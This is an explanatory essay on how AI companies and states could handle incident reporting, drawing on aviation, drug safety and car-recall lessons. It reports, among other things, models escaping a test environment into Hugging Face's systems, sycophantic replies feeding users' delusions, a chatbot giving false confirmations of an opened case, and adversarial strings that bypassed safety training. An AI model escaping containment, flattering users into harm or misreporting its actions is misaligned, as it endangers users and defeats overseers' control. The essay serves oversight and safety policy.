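Nobody outside government knows how many critical safety incidents developers reported to California in 2026. The law exempts the reports from public records requests, and the state's first anonymized summary is due from January 1, 2027. New York's follows in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. Two doctors found Guidant's earlier short circuits in the FDA's public database, but outside researchers can't search these reports.

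Before SB 53 took effect, only three of 13 AI companies in a Stanford study regularly reported incidents, according to CalMatters (2025).

In the best-known case, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into Hugging Face's systems. California said the incident fell short of the reporting threshold in its law, SB 53, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026). Nobody was hurt, and the known damage was far below $1 billion. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Gavin Newsom should have signed Wiener's stricter 2024 bill instead of vetoing it.

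Members of the public, like developers, can report directly to California's emergency services office through a confidential portal, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. The office must review developers' reports but only "may" review the public's, and each report must explain why the event is a critical safety incident. A user like Brooks could file a report, but his case would not qualify. New York and Illinois will have the same arrangement.

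### Demands for wider reporting

State attorneys general have asked for reports about the kind of harm these laws leave out. In December 2025, 42 of them wrote to 13 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Character Technologies, about "sycophantic and delusional" replies. They wanted companies to treat harm to users' mental health much like a security breach, by publishing timelines for detecting and responding to such replies and directly notifying users who received harmful ones. They also asked for independent audits and for outside researchers to be free to publish findings without a company's approval.

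The attorneys general asked the companies to commit to these steps by January 16, 2026. Their letter created no new legal duty, but they can sue under existing consumer protection law. The notification step would have required OpenAI to tell users who had received dangerous replies from GPT-4o, which would have answered one of Georgetown Law's questions about the model.

In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to amend SB 53 to expand its safeguards (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*). In September, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to develop safety regulations (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*). The resulting recommendations include broader incident reporting and a power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, 2026, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting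 even stronger*). Newsom's office cited dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms.

Any broader duty will also need people to read the reports. According to *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, California still has to decide how to triage information about incidents.

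## What an AI company's incident process would have to do

California can triage only the reports that developers send it, and the state laws don't cover most of the harm that ChatGPT's users have described, so the companies have to do most of the sorting. Nobody has tested a complete incident process for AI models, but aviation, medicine and software engineering have tried nearly every part of one, and some of what they learned is good enough to copy.

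### Intake

GM kept its records of stalls separate from its records of airbag failures, and OpenAI's support desk, safety researchers and chief executive each received reports that nobody connected. An AI company needs one record for support tickets, flagged conversations, social media posts, warnings from staff and findings from outside researchers. The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel proposed a customer team that would have pooled Toyota's sources in much the same way.

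Each entry should include the details that let someone find a pattern later, such as the model version, the user's settings, the hardware that produced the answer, and the date. Staff could explain Ford's fuel pump problems, Claude's bugs and ChatGPT's goblins only after sorting the reports by details like these. The record also has to link duplicates, because a user might press thumbs-down, write to support and post on social media about one bad conversation, and three separate entries would look like the start of a cluster.

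Users' own accounts are worth collecting. Britain's Yellow Card scheme has gathered doctors' reports of suspected drug reactions since 1964, and it opened to patients nationwide in 2005. Anthony Avery and colleagues compared two years of reports, about a fifth of them from patients. Patients described reactions in more detail than professionals did, and the share of serious reports was similar in both groups.

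Urgent reports need to reach a person. A company can prevent false confirmations like the ones Allan Brooks received by having its case system, rather than the model, send confirmations. The model should either be able to open a real case or tell the user that it can't. Reading the urgent reports need not take many people. Suppose a company receives 5 million support tickets a year, and one in 1,000 describes an injury or a danger to life. That is about 14 a day, which one person could read at half an hour each. If the filter that finds these tickets also picks out nine harmless ones for each, the company needs nine or ten people, which a firm with hundreds of millions of users can afford.

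### Reports from staff: the lesson of aviation

In December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. The crew had misunderstood what their clearance allowed. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the ground. United warned its own pilots, but no system existed for warning TWA's.

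The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) started a reporting program in 1975, but pilots did not want to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses. In 1976 the FAA turned the program over to NASA, which has no power over pilots. Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System read the reports, call the reporter if they need more detail, and remove anything that identifies the person. The FAA will not fine or suspend a pilot for an inadvertent violation if the pilot reported it within ten days and has a clean record for the previous five years. This protection does not cover accidents, crimes or deliberate violations.

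NASA has received more than two million reports, which shows that pilots trust the system. It is harder to show that the system made flying safer, since accident rates fell over the same decades for many other reasons. Denmark is a clearer test of whether protection brings in reports. It made aviation reports confidential and exempt from punishment in 2001, and its air traffic controllers filed 980 reports in the following year, up from 15 in the year before. Most of the new reports described minor events, but reports of aircraft coming too close together also rose, to between 40 and 50, because controllers had not been reporting some of these serious cases.

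AI companies could copy both parts of the American arrangement by having an outside body receive staff reports and by promising not to punish honest mistakes. The outside body could also pass warnings between companies. Anthropic had a test for sycophancy in 2022, yet OpenAI released an update in 2025 without testing for it. The promise would need clear limits, as the FAA's has. It might not protect an employee who gave confidential material to a reporter, and OpenAI says it dismissed the three safety researchers over sensitive information. But staff who know what the promise covers have less reason to keep quiet about the problems that fall within it.

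### Triage by the worst plausible harm

A user who had just felt a strong earthquake asked ChatGPT where its epicenter was. Sheahan describes how ChatGPT confidently gave the details of a different earthquake, then insisted that there was no evidence of a recent one in the user's area. A reviewer who classified this report by its fault would file it under outdated sources, but one who classified it by the worst plausible harm would see that someone might stay in a damaged building during the aftershocks.

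In 2010 an industry working group on airline risk published a scheme in which the person sorting a report answers two questions. If the event had turned into an accident, what would the most credible outcome have been? How effective were the remaining safeguards? A Cobalt that stalls on a main road scores badly on both, because the credible outcome is a fatal crash and the only remaining safeguard is a driver trying to steer without power assistance. GM's engineers instead asked what usually happened, which was that the driver coasted to the side of the road.

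The process would have to limit reviewers to credible outcomes, because a reviewer with enough imagination can connect any complaint to a death. One workable rule is to have reviewers write down each step from the fault to the harm, and to require that each step has happened somewhere before. The AI judges that Sheahan tested already score the severity of each problem they find from 0 to 7. A company could ask such a judge for a second score for the credible outcome, though nobody has published a test of this.

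A rare, severe case should stay open even if the evidence is thin. American regulators did this with RotaShield, a vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhea in infants. In trials, 5 of 10,054 vaccinated infants and 1 of 4,633 others developed a dangerous bowel obstruction. The difference could easily have been chance. The vaccine went on sale in 1998, but officials knew to watch for the condition. By July 1999 they had 15 reports and advised doctors to stop using the vaccine while they investigated. Later studies confirmed a risk of roughly one extra case per 10,000 infants.

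That decision also harmed poorer countries, where rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year. The maker withdrew the vaccine, and those countries had to wait several more years for another one. The pause was easy to justify in the United States, where few children died of the disease. An AI company that withdraws a model worldwide faces a similar problem, because some users depend on it even if others should not have it.

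Reviewers who close a case should record what would make them reopen it. GM's engineers could have written in 2005 that they would look again if a stall turned out to disable another safety system, and Ford's group could have written in 2023 that it would look again if claims rose. Software can check each new report against these conditions. A company should also reopen cases when it changes its rules, which OpenAI did not do when it loosened its criteria for calling the police.

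### Finding clusters: the proportional reporting ratio

Drug regulators lack a denominator for their reports, so they compare reports with other reports. Suppose a company has the following counts, which are invented.

| | Reports that mention the harm | All reports |
|---|---|---|
| New model | 30 | 2,000 |
| All other models | 60 | 20,000 |

The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is the share of the new model's reports that mention the harm, divided by the same share for the other models:

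PRR = (30 / 2,000) / (60 / 20,000) = 1.5% / 0.3% = 5.

If only one user in ten reports anything, both shares and the ratio stay the same. The method requires only that, relative to people with other problems, people who suffer this harm are about as likely to report it whichever model they use.

Stephen Evans, Patrick Waller and Sarah Davis, who worked on British drug safety, proposed the usual cut-offs in 2001. A combination of drug and reaction deserves a closer look if the PRR is at least 2, there are at least three reports, and a statistic called chi-squared is at least 4. Chi-squared measures how far the counts are from what chance would produce. If a and b are the new model's reports with and without the harm, c and d are the same for the other models, and N is the total, then

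chi-squared = N(ad − bc)² / ((a + b)(c + d)(a + c)(b + d)).

In the example this comes to about 64. If the harm were equally common in both groups of reports, the company would expect about 8 reports of it for the new model, but it has 30.

Evans and colleagues tried the method on 15 newly marketed drugs and got 481 signals. Of these, 70 percent were reactions that doctors already knew about, 13 percent probably came from the patient's illness, and 17 percent needed further investigation. The known reactions show that the method finds real effects. An AI company should expect a similar mix, with many reports about users who were unwell before they opened the chatbot. It should also expect false alarms. If it compares 10 models on 200 kinds of harm, it makes 2,000 comparisons, and up to about 45 of them would pass the chi-squared test by chance in the direction that suggests harm. The other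 two cut-offs remove some of these.

Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction, as three changes to the example show.

| What happens | New model | Other models | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 of 2,000 | 60 of 20,000 | 5 |
| A news story prompts 100 more reports of the harm from the new model's users | 130 of 2,100 | 60 of 20,000 | 21 |
| The story prompts 300 more from the other models' users instead | 30 of 2,000 | 360 of 20,300 | 0.8 |
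| 3,000 people complain that the new model seems cold | 30 of 5,000 | 60 of 20,000 | 2 |

In the last row, a flood of unrelated complaints, like those about GPT-5's tone, makes a dangerous fault look like a smaller share of all reports. Analysts can reduce these effects by calculating the ratio from reports that arrived before the story, and again without the most common complaint. They also have to read the 30 reports, because the ratio is only a guide to where to look.

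An AI company can go further than a drug regulator because it knows how many conversations each model has had, so it can also calculate a rate per million conversations. Neither figure will reveal a user who is delighted with a model that feeds their delusion. To find such cases, the company has to read a random sample of conversations. A sample of 10,000 would contain about ten cases of a problem that affects one conversation in 1,000, but almost certainly none of a problem that affects one in a million. Random reading can therefore find common harms that nobody complains about, but the company still needs reports to find rare ones.

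### Escalation: a name, a deadline and a reason

The Toyota North American Quality Advisory Panel worried that making everyone responsible for safety would leave nobody accountable for it. It praised Toyota for including American executives in recall decisions, but warned that committees can be slow when a safety problem is urgent, and advised the company to consider other ways of deciding in an emergency. For an AI company, the simplest alternative is to give one named person on duty the power to pause a release.

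That person needs a deadline that runs from when the report arrives. GM and OpenAI both quoted times that left out the wait before a case entered the formal process. Even a few days' delay matters. Suppose an update seriously harms one user in 100,000 each week. If the company has 800 million weekly users, that is about 1,100 people a day, a rate that car defects rarely reach.

A decision not to act should come with a written reason. U.S. law already requires this of the Secretary of Transportation, who must answer recommendations from the National Transportation Safety Board within 90 days and give reasons for any refusal. The board investigates accidents but cannot order anyone to make changes. By its own count, recipients adopt more than 80 percent of its recommendations, though this does not prove that the duty to explain is why. A written refusal does at least identify someone who can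 be asked about it later, whereas Valukas could not find out who had made GM's decisions.

Employees who disagree with the reason need to be able to appeal to someone outside the product team, whose pay and targets do not depend on the release. Heart medicine provides strong evidence for giving outsiders this power. In the 1980s many doctors prescribed drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats after a heart attack, on the theory that fewer irregular beats meant fewer deaths. A large American trial, the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, compared the drugs with a placebo. A monitoring board independent of the doctors treating the patients checked the results as they came in, against limits agreed beforehand. In 1989 it stopped two of the drugs early. Of 755 patients who took them, 63 had died, compared with 26 of 743 who took the placebo.

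The drugs suppressed irregular heartbeats, so every doctor who looked at a patient's chart saw them working. The monitoring board could see the harm because it counted deaths and nobody on it had to defend the drugs. User approval misled OpenAI in April 2025 much as the charts had misled the doctors.

### Action: deciding on a rollback before launch

OpenAI had to decide how much weight to give its testers' unease when the GPT-4o launch was already pending. A company can settle such questions in advance, before anyone has a launch to defend. The following conditions are invented, but each addresses a failure that has already happened.

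| What the company learns | What it has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| A tester says the model breaks one of the company's own published rules | Hold the release until the named decider answers in writing |
| One credible report that the model contributed to a death or a hospitalization | Have a person read the conversation the same day |
| Three or more reports of a severe harm and a PRR of at least 2 | Stop extending the release to more users and read the reports |
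| A cause that affects every user, even if few have complained | Roll back, or switch off the feature |

The last row is there because of Philips, whose tests had shown why its foam crumbled while the number of complaints was still low.

Releasing in stages makes these conditions far more useful. At the invented rate above, a release to 1 percent of users would harm about 80 people in the first week instead of 8,000, and a company that is looking for 80 cases can find them. OpenAI promised in 2025 to add an optional "alpha" phase in which users could give feedback before a launch. These volunteers will notice a strange tone, but they are probably unlike the people who slid into delusions without complaining, so the company still needs to release to a small random group of users afterward.

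The company also needs an earlier version that is safe to restore. The version OpenAI restored in April 2025 was still too flattering. A company that tests each version for the same faults will know in advance which one to restore.

Careless warnings also do harm. In October 1995, Britain's drug regulators warned that certain contraceptive pills roughly doubled the risk of a blood clot. That meant 25 to 30 cases a year per 100,000 women instead of about 15; the figure in pregnancy is about 60. Many women stopped taking the pill, and by one estimate the scare led to 13,000 extra abortions in England and Wales the next year. A company that tells users about a dangerous fault should therefore say how many people the fault affects and what to do instead of just giving up the product.

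### Postmortems without blame

Software companies write a postmortem after a serious outage, and many require it to explain what people knew and why their actions made sense at the time, without accusing anyone. Google's engineers, who published their practice in 2016, also decide in advance which events need a postmortem, such as any loss of data or any fault that a person noticed before the monitoring did. Under that last rule, OpenAI would have had to write one about Brooks's case, because he found the problem himself.

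A company can learn from its postmortems what usually sets off its outages. Google sorted thousands of its postmortems from 2010 to 2017 by trigger, and in 68 percent of them the trigger was a change Google had made to a program or its settings. A company that knows this will look first at its latest change and undo it before it understands the cause. Anthropic's three faults in the spring of 2026 also came from its own changes.

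The evidence that removing blame helps is thinner. In a 1996 study, Amy Edmondson compared medication errors in eight hospital units. She expected better teams to make fewer errors, but they reported more, apparently because their nurses were more willing to discuss mistakes. Eight units is a small sample, but the result is consistent with the Danish figures and with the Four Seasons executives' distrust of a short list of glitches.

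A blameless postmortem does not suit every case. After the spring of 2012, people at GM knew about the danger and hid it, as did people at Guidant in its statements to the FDA. NASA's system excludes deliberate violations for this reason. An AI company would need someone who is not writing the postmortem to decide whether a blameless one suits the case.

### Researchers outside the company

Outside researchers find faults that a company's staff miss, but a researcher who tests a model for dangerous behavior may break its terms of use and lose the account, or face a lawsuit. Shayne Longpre and more than 30 co-authors proposed a remedy in a 2025 paper, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They want:

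1. a standard form for reporting a flaw, with the version of the system, a description of the flaw and the steps to reproduce it
2. programs at each company that accept reports about any kind of flaw, and a promise not to take legal action against researchers who follow the rules
3. a shared center that passes a report to every company whose models may have the same flaw

The third item matters more for AI than for most products. In 2023, researchers found strings of nonsense text that made open models ignore their safety training, and many of the same strings worked on ChatGPT, Google's Bard and, less often, Claude. A researcher who told only one company would have left the others exposed, just as United's warning left TWA exposed.

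Longpre and colleagues borrow from computer security, where such programs have a track record. In 2016 the US Defense Department invited hackers to attack some of its public websites for a few weeks. More than 250 people submitted at least one report, and the department judged 138 of the flaws to be valid, new and eligible for a reward. The comparison is imperfect because a security flaw either lets an attacker in or doesn't, and a second engineer can check it within hours. Assessing a report that a model is too flattering takes more judgment, so a program for AI flaws would receive more reports that are neither clearly right nor clearly wrong. It would also have to handle a large volume of reports, because a chatbot's users can produce an odd answer whenever they like.

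### Evaluators inside the company

Since the autumn of 2026, a few outsiders have been able to look inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Apollo Research argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which began much earlier in development. Many risks also depend on how a company monitors its models and responds to worrying behavior, and nobody can test that from outside.

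Anthropic went first. It gave company equipment and workspace to six people from the nonprofit METR, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes. It can require METR to remove information in narrow categories set in advance, such as customers' data, legally privileged material and details of how Anthropic builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a removal was justified.

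The first results show how much those terms matter. METR's staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, putting in the equivalent of about two and a half full-time jobs. They held about fifteen interviews and took no payment. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Readers can learn METR's conclusion and whether it depends on hidden evidence, but they can't check the conclusion themselves. METR still disagreed with Anthropic publicly. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the models of July 2026 was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. GM's committees had nobody who could publish a second opinion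 on whether a threshold had been passed.

OpenAI's program is more restricted. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the four assessors. In September, Altman had promised outsiders "employee-like access".

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Limits on what it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models work against their developers, with six staff for four months | OpenAI can request redactions, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable; OpenAI must confirm what employees said, or Apollo must establish it independently |
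| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests, for six weeks from early December | Redactions of non-public information; nothing about models that only OpenAI uses |
| METR | Bad behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | OpenAI can redact confidential information |
| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Writes mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will publish findings |

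Most of these terms come from Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and from the announcements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. The ban on publishing about internal models leaves a serious gap, because the models that broke into Hugging Face's systems were still under evaluation. However, Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and can take disputes there. OpenAI could open the same route to its employees, whose appeals now stop at senior leaders.

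The rule about employees' statements also matters because if staff take no notes, as happened at GM, an evaluator may find no independent proof of what an employee says. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) stresses that Apollo may explain the conditions and limits of its work, and Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm a statement. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, said in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Apollo's staff must also involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with any employee the company has not approved. OpenAI replied that embedded assessment has no standards yet, that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

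OpenAI has a reasonable case for some of this, because an evaluator may misreport a remark heard in a corridor, and the rule gives the company a chance to correct the error. But OpenAI would be almost as well protected if it had a fixed deadline to respond, after which the evaluator could publish the remark as unconfirmed.

None of the arrangements at OpenAI covers the support desk. The four assessors look at models during training and internal use, so they would probably never see an email like Brooks's or a flagged account like the Tumbler Ridge one. An outsider who sampled closed complaints and banned accounts could estimate how many decisions were wrong, which nobody outside the company can do today.

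Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot choose or dismiss its examiners. METR is at Anthropic by invitation, and OpenAI approves each of Transluce's staff. Even bank examiners need someone to act on what they find. When Silicon Valley Bank failed in 2023, it had 31 open supervisory findings, about three times as many as similar banks had.

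### Where the comparison with cars and devices fails

An AI company is in a better position than a carmaker because it has logs and can replace a faulty version within days. But a company that publishes a model's weights gives up the ability to replace it quickly, because nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

The comparison fails most clearly over what counts as a defect. GM had a torque specification for its ignition switch, and anyone with a gauge could see that the part fell below it. A chatbot has written rules, but no instrument measures whether a reply was too flattering. Sheahan describes a user who asked ChatGPT for help making a girl cry and got increasingly aggressive tactics. The method flagged the conversation because the user became anxious, but the rule that ChatGPT broke exists to protect the girl. She was not a user, had no log to send anyone, and may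 never have known that a chatbot was involved. Triage staff will need a collection of past cases, with the reasons for each decision, to apply to new ones much as courts use precedents.

A chatbot's users produce far more text than NHTSA's screeners ever faced, so software has to do most of the first reading. Software has only recently become good enough for this. In Sheahan's tests, OpenAI's o1, then about a year old, was not capable enough for this kind of auditing. Using a model to do the reading also creates a new weakness, because it may overlook faults it shares with the model it is judging.

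Privacy is the hardest difference to design around. Unlike a fuel pump, a conversation may reveal its owner's illness, affair or crime. People who opt out of OpenAI's search for unknown faults are missing from its results, and they may include those with the most sensitive problems. A company can ask for consent when a user complains, with a button that attaches the conversation and shows the user exactly what staff will see. That would have been enough for Brooks, who was already sending excerpts. For people who never complain, software could count signs of harm without showing anyone the text, and a person could read a conversation only if the possible harm were severe enough to justify it.
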